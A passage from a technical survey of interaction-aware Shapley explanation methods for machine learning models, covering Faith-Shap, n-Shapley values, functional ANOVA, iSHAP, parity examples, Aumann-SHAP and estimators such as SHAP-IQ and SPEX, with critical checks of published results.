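Exact scores would have taken 32,768 evaluations for each review and 131,072 for each bank customer. The reductions are large, but part of the difference between the indices comes from the estimation methods. Tsai and colleagues used regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings of the features for the other two. Fumagalli and colleagues later also estimated the SII by regression, and on tabular data their method clearly beat the existing sampling methods. The error threshold is also the same for all three indices, so an index with smaller scores can meet it more easily.

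The best-known example from the film reviews begins "I have Never forgot this movie". The model gives the review a 99.2% probability of being positive. Faith-Shap gives "Never" a score of −0.163, "forgot" −0.254 and the pair 0.818, so the words are negative separately but strongly positive together. The other indices also rank this pair first, with scores of 1.077 for Shapley–Taylor and 1.166 for the SII.

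The conflicting signs from the workers' game don't appear here. Tsai and colleagues list the 15 largest scores under each of the three indices for five reviews, and no pair changes sign between a review's three lists. This is weak evidence of agreement, since the lists leave out the small scores, whose signs a change of weights could most easily reverse.

The smaller scores are also uncertain. The paper reports the pair "only good" as −0.375 in its main table and −0.243 in its appendix, and the scores for three other phrases also differ between the two tables. The scores are all estimates from 4,000 sampled sets. The regression also included a penalty that pulls scores towards 0, so the published numbers are not exactly the best fit that defines Faith-Shap.

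## Predicting income: n-Shapley values and additive models

The SHAP matrix scores single features and pairs. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg extend it to feature sets of any size and call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the order of explanation, written here as k. The scores are the Shapley values at k = 1, the entries of the SHAP matrix at k = 2, and the Möbius coefficients at the highest order.

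### How the scores change with the order

To go from order k − 1 to order k, the definition gives every set of k features its Shapley interaction index (SII) and then corrects the scores of all smaller sets. A set S with s features, where s is less than k, gets

new score(S) = old score(S) + B(k − s) · Σ SII(T),

where the sum runs over every set T of k features that contains S. The factors B are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence from number theory that begins B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6, B(3) = 0, B(4) = −1/30.

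These numbers keep the scores efficient. The old scores already add up to the prediction minus the starting value, so the scores of the smaller sets must fall by the total that the new sets add. A new pair contains two single features, so each feature loses half of the pair's score. A new triple contains three pairs and three single features. If each pair loses half of the triple's score, the total falls by 3/2 of that score, which is too much, so each single feature gains 1/6 of it: 1 − 3/2 + 3/6 = 0. The same balancing at higher orders produces the rest of the sequence.

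For a model that returns 1 if all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, the scores are:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single feature | 1/3 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Each pair | no score | 1/2 | 0 |
| The triple | no score | no score | 1 |
| Sum of all scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 2, for example, each feature belongs to two pairs with an SII of 1/2, so its score is 1/3 − 1/2 · (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. A reader who asks for more detail about the same prediction therefore sees a feature go from helpful to harmful to irrelevant. (The paper also prints a general formula for these scores, but one of its binomial coefficients is wrong. It would give each feature 1/12 at k = 2, and the scores would add up to 1.75.)

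With more features, the sign can change several times. For a product of ten features, the score of each single feature is 0.1, −0.4, 0.35, 0.35, −0.35, −0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0 and 0 as k rises from 1 to 10. Faith-Shap's scores also alternate in sign but swing less, starting with 0.1, −0.15 and 0.13.

### When an explanation recovers the model

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of curves, one for each feature. A GAM of order k can also include terms that depend on up to k features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that an explanation of order k recovers the components of such a model exactly. The theorem covers n-Shapley values, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap, which all give the same scores in this case.

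The proof shows that such a model has no Möbius coefficients above order k. If a set S has more than k features, every term in the model leaves out at least one of them, say feature i. The coefficient m(S) is a signed sum of the values of all subsets of S, and these subsets can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they include i and have opposite signs. If making i available doesn't change the expected value of a term without i, the term cancels out of m(S). The three indices differ only in how they distribute coefficients above order k, so they give the same values for this model.

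The cancellation depends on the value function. Interventional SHAP uses whole-row marginal filling, which sets the available features to their values and lets the others vary as they do in the data. Setting feature i then has no effect on a term that doesn't use it, so the theorem holds however strongly the features are correlated. Observational SHAP uses conditional filling, where learning i also changes the distribution of the features correlated with it, so the theorem requires independent features.

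For the model x₁ + x₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, observational SHAP gives the first feature a Shapley value of (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. At ρ = 0.8, two people with x₁ = 1 get Shapley values of 1.0 and 1.8 for x₁ if their values of x₂ are 1 and −1, although the model uses x₁ the same way for both. Interventional SHAP gives both of them 1. This argument for interventional SHAP needs no causal assumptions about the world, as long as "intervening" means changing a number in the program's input.

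Bordt and von Luxburg checked the theorem with KernelSHAP, which estimates interventional SHAP by sampling. They trained a GAM without interactions on commuting-time data and compared its curve for one feature, the area where a person works, with that feature's KernelSHAP values. The values lay almost exactly on the curve, even at its jumps.

Other sampling methods don't always preserve this property. The paper *Shapley Values* (2025) studies paired sampling, which evaluates each sample together with its mirror image. When the samples are orders of the features, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for features that interact only in pairs and only among themselves. A feature enters before its partner in one order and after it in the other, so it gets half of their interaction. The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP lacks this property, even for features that don't interact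 at all.

### What the income models contain

For their main example, Bordt and von Luxburg used Folktables, a package of US census data, to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000 in 2016. The data cover 152,149 people with ten features each, so a full explanation of one prediction has 1,023 scores. They trained four classifiers: a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases its prediction on the 30 most similar people in the training data.

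The random forest's scores for one person in the test set were plotted at k = 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each plot divides every interaction equally among its features, so the parts of each feature's bar add up to its Shapley value. At k = 10, the bars show that the forest uses interactions of very high order, none of which are visible at k = 1. But the bars don't show which features interact with each other.

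The plot for the nearest-neighbour classifier shows the score of age against age for everyone in the test set. At k = 1, people of the same age have widely scattered scores, because each Shapley value includes a share of the interactions between age and the person's other features. The scatter narrows at k = 2 and k = 4. At k = 10 the score depends only on age and the points form a single curve.

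To compare models, Bordt and von Luxburg average the sizes of the feature sets in a decomposition, weighting each set by the absolute value of its component. For the three-feature flat, leaving out the starting value, the components add up to 70 for single features, 70 for pairs and 30 for the triple. The average size is therefore (70 + 2 · 70 + 3 · 30)/170, or about 1.8. A GAM without interactions has an average of 1.

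They calculated this for the four classifiers on the income data and three other datasets. The GAMs were fairly accurate on all four datasets, and on the more complex ones a model with interactions was usually slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. Some interaction therefore seems necessary for the best accuracy, but a model can have much more interaction than it needs.

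The comparison is small, and the measure has two weaknesses. Like the H-statistic, it changes with the features' means even if the model stays the same. Noise also inflates it, because errors in hundreds of small components can't cancel once their signs are removed. In one explanation from the commuting data, an eight-way component fell from 0.0052 with 500 background rows to 0.0004 with all 133,549, while the components for influential single features hardly changed. In simulations, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have required a prohibitive number of samples.

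A high degree of interaction doesn't necessarily make a model hard to explain, either. For example, one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the 30 people it is based on.

### Why the decomposition is not unique

The Möbius coefficients split a function into components that each depend on one set of features, but many other splits are possible. For any numbers a and b,

x₁x₂ = ab + b(x₁ − a) + a(x₂ − b) + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b).

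The product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction when the baseline (a, b) is (0, 0), but when the baseline is (10, 10) and x₁ and x₂ are close to 10, it consists mostly of separate effects. Both decompositions are correct, and their terms are the Möbius coefficients for the two baselines.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this correspondence holds for any decomposition. If we define v(S) as the sum of the components for all subsets of S, the Möbius coefficients of v are the original components. Choosing a decomposition is therefore equivalent to choosing a value function. "Recovering the components" means recovering those of the chosen value function, which may differ from the terms in the modeller's formula.

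Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical method, makes the choice by requiring every component except the constant to average 0 over each of its features. When the features are independent, only one decomposition meets this requirement. Its components are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the model's variance. For the product, a and b must then be the features' means, which makes the interaction's share of the variance H².

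When features are correlated, the components generally are too. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) credits Stone and Hooker with clarifying that uncorrelated components follow from independent features and can't simply be required. In 2007 Hooker proposed a weaker condition, under which each component only has to be uncorrelated with functions of some, but not all, of its own features. For x₁ + x₂, this gives the components x₁ and x₂ and no interaction even when the features are correlated, whereas conditional filling gives one.

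### A grid of explanation methods

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use these decompositions to sort existing methods by two choices. The first is how absent features are filled in (baseline, marginal or conditional), which determines the components. The second is how much of the higher-order components a score includes. A pure effect includes none of them because it compares values with no other features available, while a full effect includes all of them because every other feature is available. A partial effect, such as a Shapley value, includes a share.

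They apply the second choice to single features, to the joint effect of a group and to interactions. For the three-feature flat, using the SII for the partial interaction, the results are:

| | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| View and balcony, joint effect | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| View and balcony, interaction | 50 | 35 | 20 |

The next table shows where some of the existing methods belong.

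| Filling | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute (the effect of a group added to the baseline) | Faith-Shap, joint Shapley values | Occlusion (removing one part of the input), ICE curves |
| Marginal | Partial dependence, H-statistic | Interventional SHAP, SHAP interaction values | Permutation importance |
| Conditional | M-plots (the average prediction among rows with a given feature value) | Observational SHAP | PredDiff for image patches |

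A method's row is often a matter of convention. Faith-Shap, for instance, works with any value function.

The choice of column can reverse the sign of an effect. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" has a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". The choice of row matters as much. In a simulation with four normally distributed features, each pair correlated at 0.9, conditional filling gave all four about the same pure effect, although the model used only three.

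Pure and full effects also require far fewer values of the game. Each requires four for a pair, while an exact partial effect in a model with ten features requires 1,024. Reporting both pure and full effects shows whether the interaction depends on the other features, but it can miss what happens when only some of those features are present. In the workers' game, for example, a pair's interaction is most negative when exactly one other worker is present.

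The framework also covers scores for whole datasets, where v(S) is the variance of the model's expected output, or the model's accuracy, when only the features in S are available. In a model of Californian house prices, latitude and longitude had a negative pure interaction in the variance game under marginal filling, which Fumagalli and colleagues read as redundancy. But in that game even the additive model x₁ + x₂ has an interaction of 2ρ if both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, because the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ. Latitude and longitude are strongly negatively correlated in California, so the negative score could arise without any interaction in the model.

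### Checking SHAP against an additive model

Someone who wants to keep single-feature scores can first check whether interactions matter for the task. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu propose testing this by training a GAM without interactions on the same data. If the GAM easily matches the black-box model's accuracy, SHAP values can generally be trusted on that dataset. If it can't, the SHAP values probably hide important interactions. Enouen and Liu compared neural networks with additive models on three tasks.

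| Task | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error, lower is better) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of tree cover (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The test gives a warning in all three cases. For bike rentals and tree cover, a GAM with a few interactions performs as well as the network, so one could use it instead of explaining the network. For the bird images, even a GAM that combines nine neighbouring patches performs far worse than the network. Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP oversimplifies the network, but acknowledge that a better-designed GAM might close part of the gap.

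Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because accuracy is a property of the task and SHAP explains one particular model. The GAM tended to be more accurate than the nearest-neighbour classifiers of Bordt and von Luxburg, so the classifier would pass the test, but its Shapley values for age still contained interactions with many other features. Enouen and Liu also mention a stricter version, in which the GAM has to reproduce the black-box model's predictions. This would detect the classifier's interactions, but it could still miss interactions that affect only artificial inputs, which interventional SHAP uses.

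With conditional filling, a model can match an additive model perfectly and still have Shapley values that mix its features. Enouen and Liu prove that when features are correlated, some additive models, such as x₁ + x₂, have interactions in the conditional decomposition, even though they pass the test by definition. A failed test also doesn't show which features interact or which predictions the interactions affect.

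### Grouping features that interact

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, keep the interactions but shorten the list of scores. One prediction of bike rentals from ten features had 751 nonzero n-Shapley values. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups and gives each group one score. In the same example, it put season, humidity and temperature in one group and the day of the week and wind speed in another.

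The method works in three steps:

1. For each pair of features, it samples contexts and uses a statistical test to check whether the average discrete derivative differs from 0. Pairs that pass become links in a network.
2. It searches for groups whose values, each measured with only that group available, add up as closely as possible to the prediction. A penalty for every pair inside a group discourages large groups, and features can share a group only if a chain of links connects them.
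3. It treats each group as a single player and computes the groups' Shapley values.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a random forest that predicts whether hospitalised Covid-19 patients survive. For a 55-year-old with diabetes and hypertension, the SHAP value for hypertension was 7.1 percentage points in favour of survival. The n-Shapley explanation had 2,516 coefficients, including 7.8 points for age and hypertension, and −9.0 for age, hypertension, race and diabetes. The published tables list only nine features for this patient, which allow at most 511 coefficients, so the 2,516 probably include other features. iSHAP reduced the explanation to six groups, one of which combined age, hypertension and diabetes and had a large positive interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that both conditions are less dangerous at 55 than for the older patients who make up much of the data.

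They also tested how well the explanations predict the model's outputs for new rows. They combined features from two rows to create a third, then added up the contributions those features had in their original rows. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's sums explained about 90% of the variance in the model's outputs, compared with 60% to 70% for SHAP, n-Shapley values and LIME.

iSHAP's list is short, but each feature can belong to only one group. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, x₂ interacts separately with x₁ and x₃. iSHAP has to either leave one of them out or group all three features, and that group looks the same as one with a three-way interaction. Xu and colleagues plan to allow several interactions per feature.

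iSHAP can also miss interactions that cancel out. In the majority vote, each pair's average interaction is 0, so the test finds no links and iSHAP reports three separate voters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that requiring a significant test result improved accuracy overall, because it kept out spurious interactions. The search in the second step can miss interactions too, because it compares the groups only with the final prediction. For x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ with all four features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the prediction is 0 and each feature alone is worth 0. Four separate features therefore fit the prediction perfectly with no penalty, and iSHAP's best explanation contains neither interaction.

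## Three-input parity: what one number per pair cannot say

Most of the scores described so far give each pair of features one signed number. Some researchers argue that no such number can describe how features work together. Their main example is a parity model, which takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 equally often in the background data, independently of the others. An absent input is equally likely to make the number of 1s odd or even, so the average output is 1/2 whatever the known inputs are. The value function is therefore 1/2 for every set except the full one, where it is the model's output. All single features and pairs have Möbius coefficients of 0. The triple's coefficient is 1/2 at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1, and −1/2 at (1, 1, 0), where the output is 0. Partial dependence is flat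 for every feature and every pair, so a pair's H-statistic is 0 divided by 0.

### Which pair scores are zero

The table gives the standard scores at (1, 1, 1). At inputs where the output is 0, all the signs are reversed.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index (SII) | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/6 | no score |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | no score |
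| Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap, k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In their June 2026 preprint *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues use this model to prove what they call a conflation theorem, which says that signed pair scores either miss the three-way effect or spread it over the pairs. They put the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap in the first group, with pair scores of 0, and the SII in the second, with pair scores of ±1/4.

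The zeros are correct only if the triple also gets a score. At k = 2, both indices distribute the triple's effect among smaller sets, so the pairs get ±1/6 and ±1/4. At k = 3, the triple's score of 1/2 describes the whole effect. The theorem places k-SII (the n-Shapley values) in one group or the other depending on the order, but doesn't make this distinction for the other two indices.

The complaint is better justified at k = 2, especially for the half of all inputs where the output is 0. At (1, 1, 0), for example, the SII of every pair is −1/4, which many users would read as redundancy. But no feature can replace another, since predicting the output better than chance requires all three.

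Aghilar and colleagues say that the theorem concerns this model and is not a general impossibility result, but they expect the same failure in models whose interactions all involve at least three features. Because parity contains only synergy, it can't show by itself that a score mixes synergy with other kinds of contribution.

### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

The preprint proposes three numbers for each feature instead of one per pair. They are based on the model's error, not its output. For each set of available features, the method fills in the absent ones from the background and averages the squared error. A feature's gain in a context is the amount by which the error falls when the feature becomes available. The method then compares three of these gains:

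- Uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context.
- Redundancy is the gain when no other feature is available, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when no other feature is available.

The three numbers in an input's profile add up to its largest gain. In the parity model, if any input is absent, then half of the time the output is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1/2. With all three inputs, the error is 0. Adding an input therefore reduces the error by 0 when no other input is present, by 0 when one other is present, and by 1/2 when both others are present, so its profile is (0, 0, 1/2). Some methods average the outputs before computing the error, which would halve the synergy, the last number in the profile, to 1/4.

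A similar decomposition in physics retrains the model for each set of features. Stochastic Hi-Fi, a method from Aghilar and colleagues, fills in absent features instead.

The profiles can separate cases with the same pair score. Two earlier games both had an interaction of −1. In the first game, either feature alone was enough, and in the second, one feature did nothing alone but cancelled the other. If we measure gains in the output, both features in the first game have the profile (0, 1, 0). The cancelling feature in the second game has (−1, 1, 0), and its negative uniqueness shows that it can lower the output.

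But a profile doesn't show which features interact, or how many. Each input has the profile (0, 0, 1/2) in both two-way and ten-way parity. Aghilar and colleagues also define scores for pairs, using the largest positive and the largest negative discrete derivative in any context. For every pair, these are 1/2 and 0 in both three-way and ten-way parity. The Möbius coefficients identify the interacting set directly.

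Part of the improvement comes from using the error instead of the output. If we applied the SII to the reduction in error, every pair would get +1/4 at every input, and the misleading negative signs would disappear.

### Results on three kinds of model

Aghilar and colleagues first trained small neural networks on synthetic data, including three-way parity with a fourth, irrelevant input. They report that their method recovers up to 411 times as much interaction as pair scores do. They calculate this ratio, their own measure, by adding up the sizes of their uniqueness, synergy and redundancy scores and dividing the total by the size of the pair score. The ratio therefore doesn't compare either method with a known answer, and it favors their method even when a pair score near 0 is correct.

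The ratio of 411 is also inconsistent with their theorem. The SII should be ±1/4 and the pair's synergy 1/2, which gives a ratio of 2. A ratio of 411 would require an SII of about 0.001 in magnitude. Averaging the positive and negative scores over many inputs before taking the absolute value could make it that small.

Another dataset provides a better test because the role of each of its eight features is known. The correlation between the estimates and the true roles was 0.98 for uniqueness, 0.85 for the synergy of single features and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs. The method largely failed to recover redundancy, with correlations of only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs, possibly because two features can carry the same information in the data even if the trained network relies on only one of them.

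The next test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Ann". The features were ten attention heads, components that move information between words. The researchers removed a head by replacing its output with its average output. For all 1,024 possible sets of heads, they measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one.

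Head 10.0 had a gain of −0.235 alone but a synergy of 1.018, so it can help considerably when certain other heads are active. Testing one head at a time would miss this. Pairs of an "induction" head, which detects repeated patterns, and a head that suppresses the repeated name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. An induction head paired with a head that detects repeated words had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy.

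Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its numbers. It describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant, but pairs that copy the right name have higher synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), as do pairs that suppress the repeated name (0.200 and 0.039). The appendix also gives the most synergistic pair a net synergy of 0.19, below its group's average of 0.38.

The profiles also depend on which heads count as features. When the researchers extended the analysis to 26 heads, the gain from head 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017, and its synergy rose from 1.348 to 2.568. The language model was the same, but "alone" now meant that 25 other heads were switched off instead of nine.

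The last test used 880 chest X-rays on which doctors had marked the area of disease. The method divided each image into 196 patches and explained an image classifier's predictions. The table compares it with GradCAM (a common way to make heat maps), two simple gradient-based methods and a random map.

| Method | Highest point inside the marked area | Overlap with the marked area | Deletion score (lower is better) |
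|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.286 | 0.134 | 0.269 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.335 | 0.114 | 0.294 |
| Random map | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.309 |
| Plain gradient | 0.433 | 0.145 | 0.315 |
| GradCAM | 0.268 | 0.142 | 0.332 |

These three measures are standard. The deletion score shows how quickly the model's output falls when the highest-ranked regions are removed first. The paper emphasises the improvement from GradCAM's 0.332 to 0.269, but the random map also beats GradCAM, at 0.309. The improvement over Integrated Gradients, the strongest alternative, is 0.025. The method also has an advantage on this measure because it calculates its scores by removing patches.

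It did worse at finding the disease. The plain gradient placed its highest point inside the marked area much more often, and GradCAM's overlap was slightly better. The difference from GradCAM in the first column was not statistically significant. None of these measures tests whether the method separates redundancy from synergy, because a heat map has only one number per patch.

### What can go wrong with extremes

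The smallest and largest gains show variation that an average would hide, but either can come from a very unusual context. In the game with eleven workers and a penalty of 0.1 per pair, a worker adds nothing alone, 1.9 with one other worker, and between 0.8 and 0 with two to ten others. If we use the smallest and largest gains, each worker's profile is (0, 0, 1.9), which looks like pure synergy. But the gain of 1.9 occurs in only 10 of the worker's 1,024 contexts, and each colleague after the first reduces the worker's gain.

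A search that covers only some of the contexts can miss the one with the smallest gain, and the estimated uniqueness is then too high. A negative estimate is therefore better evidence than a positive one, as Aghilar and colleagues point out. For the same reason, the estimated largest gain tends to be too low. The X-ray experiment took 1,000 sampling steps per image, while an image's 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ subsets.

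Noise has the opposite effect, because the smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low and the largest too high. For a complete search over ten features, with errors between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees that about 2,100 background draws for each of the 1,024 sets are enough to put every uniqueness within 0.1 of its true value, and every redundancy and synergy within 0.2, with 95% probability. That takes about 2.2 million runs of the model. To reduce noise, the researchers use the same background draws for all four terms of a discrete derivative. Sharing draws helped greatly in the GPT-2 experiment but increased the variance by about 16% on parity.

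The profile depends on the background as much as a single score does. Suppose we explain the parity model at (1, 1, 1) and set absent inputs to 0 instead of drawing them at random. The model is then correct with one or three inputs available and wrong with none or two. Each input adds 1 alone, −1 with one other and 1 with both others, so its profile is (−1, 2, 0), which shows redundancy and no synergy even though the model and input have not changed.

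Aghilar and colleagues compared two backgrounds on their synthetic data and found that redundancy and synergy changed by about 0.1 on average. They conclude that users must always report the background. For the parity data, the two backgrounds barely differed, because drawing fair bits is almost the same as drawing rows from a dataset of fair bits.

### Scores with a direction

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) propose another single number, a directional one that measures how much one feature changes the score of another. They treat the score of feature i as a new game, in which i is always available and the other features are the players. The influence of j on the score of i is the Shapley value of j in this game.

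In the new game for the view in the three-feature flat, the view's Shapley value is 30 if no other feature is available, 55 with the balcony, 40 with the top floor and 55 with both. The balcony therefore raises this value by 25 if it enters first and by 15 if it enters second, an average of 20. The top floor raises it by 10 if it enters first and by 0 if it enters second, an average of 5. The view's Shapley value of 55 consists of 30 from the view alone, 20 through the balcony and 5 through the top floor.

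When the scores are Shapley values, however, the influence is always the same in both directions. Baniecki and colleagues prove that it equals half of the pair's Shapley–Taylor score at k = 2. In the parity model, each input's Shapley value of 1/6 is the sum of 0 from the input alone and 1/12 through each of the other two. Readers still can't tell from these numbers that the effect needs all three inputs.

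The two directions of influence can differ with other scoring methods. For x₁ + x₁x₂² and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes a third of the interaction x₁x₂² to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, so the influence of x₂ on x₁ is a third of the interaction and the influence of x₁ on x₂ is two thirds. But this asymmetry depends on how we encode the input. If the model received z = x₂² instead of x₂, it would compute x₁ + x₁z, and both influences would be half of the interaction.

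Baniecki and colleagues applied the idea to models that match images with text. They combined four pictures into a grid and measured the share of the interaction that linked each word to the right picture, where random scores would get 0.25. For the model CLIP, when the text named all four objects, ordinary attention maps scored 0.25 and the directional version scored 0.90. The ordinary maps don't score each word separately, so they could hardly do better than chance. Two existing interaction methods, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86.

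For the language model Gemma 3, "embolism" increased the score of "pulmonary" in a radiology report, but "pulmonary" decreased the score of "embolism". A symmetric score cannot represent this difference. Baniecki and colleagues describe their language results as a qualitative demonstration on a few prompts, not a rigorous comparison of methods.

### Dividing an interaction along a path

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) explains the change between an input and a counterfactual, an altered input that leads to a different outcome. For example, a bank's model may reject a loan application but accept it if two entries change. The method computes the Möbius coefficients of this change, which separate three-way effects from pairwise ones, and then divides each coefficient among its features.

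The Shapley value would divide each interaction equally among its features. Aumann-SHAP instead divides each feature's move into m small steps and treats every step as a player. A feature's share is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. For the interaction x₁x₂², when both features move from 0 to 1, the share of x₁ is 1/3 + 1/(6m), which is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two and close to 1/3 with many. The rest goes to x₂, which gets more than half when m > 1 because the interaction grows faster with x₂ near the end of the path.

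In the limit, this is the division Integrated Gradients makes, so it also depends on how we encode x₂. The 1/3–2/3 split is correct only if we have already chosen to move both features at the same rate along a straight line, though Belahcen and Mussard call it the ground truth and the equal split biased. An applicant who opens a bank account first and repairs their credit history later follows a different path.

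Aumann-SHAP ranked the features differently from the equal split in 17 of 138 cases in data about German loan applicants. In one case, the interaction between having a checking account and credit history was 0.132. The equal split gave each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

Between two categories of a feature, Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the model's outputs at each category. If both features are categorical, the interaction then grows as the product of how far each has moved from its starting category to its final one, and the features get equal shares for any number of steps. The unequal shares in the loan example must therefore come from treating at least one feature as a number with meaningful values in between. For parity, whose inputs are all yes-or-no, the method gives the same shares as the Shapley value.

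In a heart disease model, a three-way interaction changed the prediction by 0.0103. An equal split gave cholesterol a share of 0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share a sign error that could misdirect treatment. That claim is too strong, because nobody knows the true share and the whole interaction is small. Neither share includes cholesterol's separate effect or its pairwise interactions, so the sign doesn't show whether lowering cholesterol would reduce the predicted risk.

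They also changed an image of a 1 into a 7, pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. The classifier's probability for a 7 reached 50% after four changes with Aumann-SHAP, five with the equal split and 14 when they started with the pixels that differed most between the two images. Most of the improvement therefore came from using Shapley values instead of pixel differences. Aumann-SHAP's finer division took one fewer change than the equal split, and this was a single example.

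## Word interactions in language models: estimating and testing the values

A passage of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Computing the exact Shapley interaction index (SII) for one pair requires the model's output for every subset of the passage's words. That is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ evaluations, a number with 302 digits. A pair's Möbius coefficient requires four evaluations, but it measures the interaction with the other 998 words removed.

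Researchers therefore run the model on a sample of masks. A mask keeps a subset of the words and replaces the rest with a placeholder. If the outputs are bounded, researchers can estimate an average such as the SII by random sampling. Reconstructing v itself requires stronger assumptions, because if v could be any function, the outputs for the sampled masks would not constrain the output for a new one. The usual assumptions are that most interactions are close to 0 (sparsity), that the large ones involve only a few words (low degree), and that a large interaction comes with large effects among some of the same words (hierarchy).

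### Sampling and regression

SHAP-IQ, the sampling method that Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2023, uses every output for every score. It rewrites an index as a sum over all sets T:

score(S) = Σ v(T) · (−1)^(s − j) · w(t − j),

where s and t are the sizes of S and T, j is the number of members of S that T contains, and w is the index's weight for a context of that size. For a pair, an output counts positively if T contains both members or neither, and negatively if it contains one. In the three-feature flat, every weight for the SII is 1/2. The score of the view and the balcony is half of 300 + 310 + 200 + 220 minus half of 230 + 220 + 270 + 240, which is 35 as before.

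The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the model on all of the smallest and largest sets, as far as the budget allows.
2. Draw other sets at random and run the model on those.
3. Multiply each random output by its weight, divide by the probability of drawing that set, and add the average to the exact part from the first step.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the estimates on 50 film reviews of 14 words each, rated by DistilBERT, a small language model. Fourteen words form only 16,384 possible sets, so they could compare the estimates with exact scores. With up to 16,384 model runs, SHAP-IQ had smaller errors than random orderings for the SII and the Shapley–Taylor index, but regression was more accurate for Faith-Shap. The first step alone, without any random draws, also did surprisingly well.

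Interactions are harder to estimate in longer texts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves that if every size of set is equally likely to be drawn, the variance of an SII estimate for s words grows with n to the power s − 1, where n is the number of words in the text and s is at least 2. If a model's output is always 1 or −1, estimating the interaction of one pair in a 1,000-word text with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200,000 runs. Most pairs in a long text probably have interactions much smaller than 0.1.

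Regression treats each masked output as one equation for the unknown scores. Tsai and colleagues used it for Faith-Shap. It also works for the SII if it fits one order at a time, as KernelSHAP-IQ does. Fumagalli and colleagues also tried fitting all orders at once, which is simpler, but the result does not converge to the SII.

For a text of 1,000 words, a regression that scores each word and each pair of words has 500,500 unknown scores. The standard solution needs a matrix with a row and a column for each score, which would take up two terabytes. There are also more unknowns than any realistic number of model runs.

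### SPEX: looking for a few large interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes v by its Fourier coefficients instead of listing the candidate interactions. The coefficient of a set T is the average of v over all masks, with a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the words in T and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For a pair, this is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction index. SPEX assumes that a few of these coefficients are large and that the large ones rarely involve more than five words.

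1. Create eight on/off switches and connect each one to a random half of the words. A word is kept if an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masks. Do this three times with new connections.
2. Make further copies of each group of masks. In each copy, reverse the state of a fixed selection of words, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept.
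3. Run the model on all the masks.
4. Transform the outputs of each group. This sorts all possible interactions into 256 bins, and each bin contains the sum of its interactions' coefficients.
5. If one large coefficient dominates a bin, identify its words. Its sign changes in a copy only if the reversed words include an odd number of the interaction's words, so each copy provides one clue. The selections come from an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, which makes it possible to decode the words even if some clues are wrong.
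6. Subtract the interaction from its bins in all three groups, which can expose smaller ones, and repeat.

A text of 1,000 words needs 55 reversed copies, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs.

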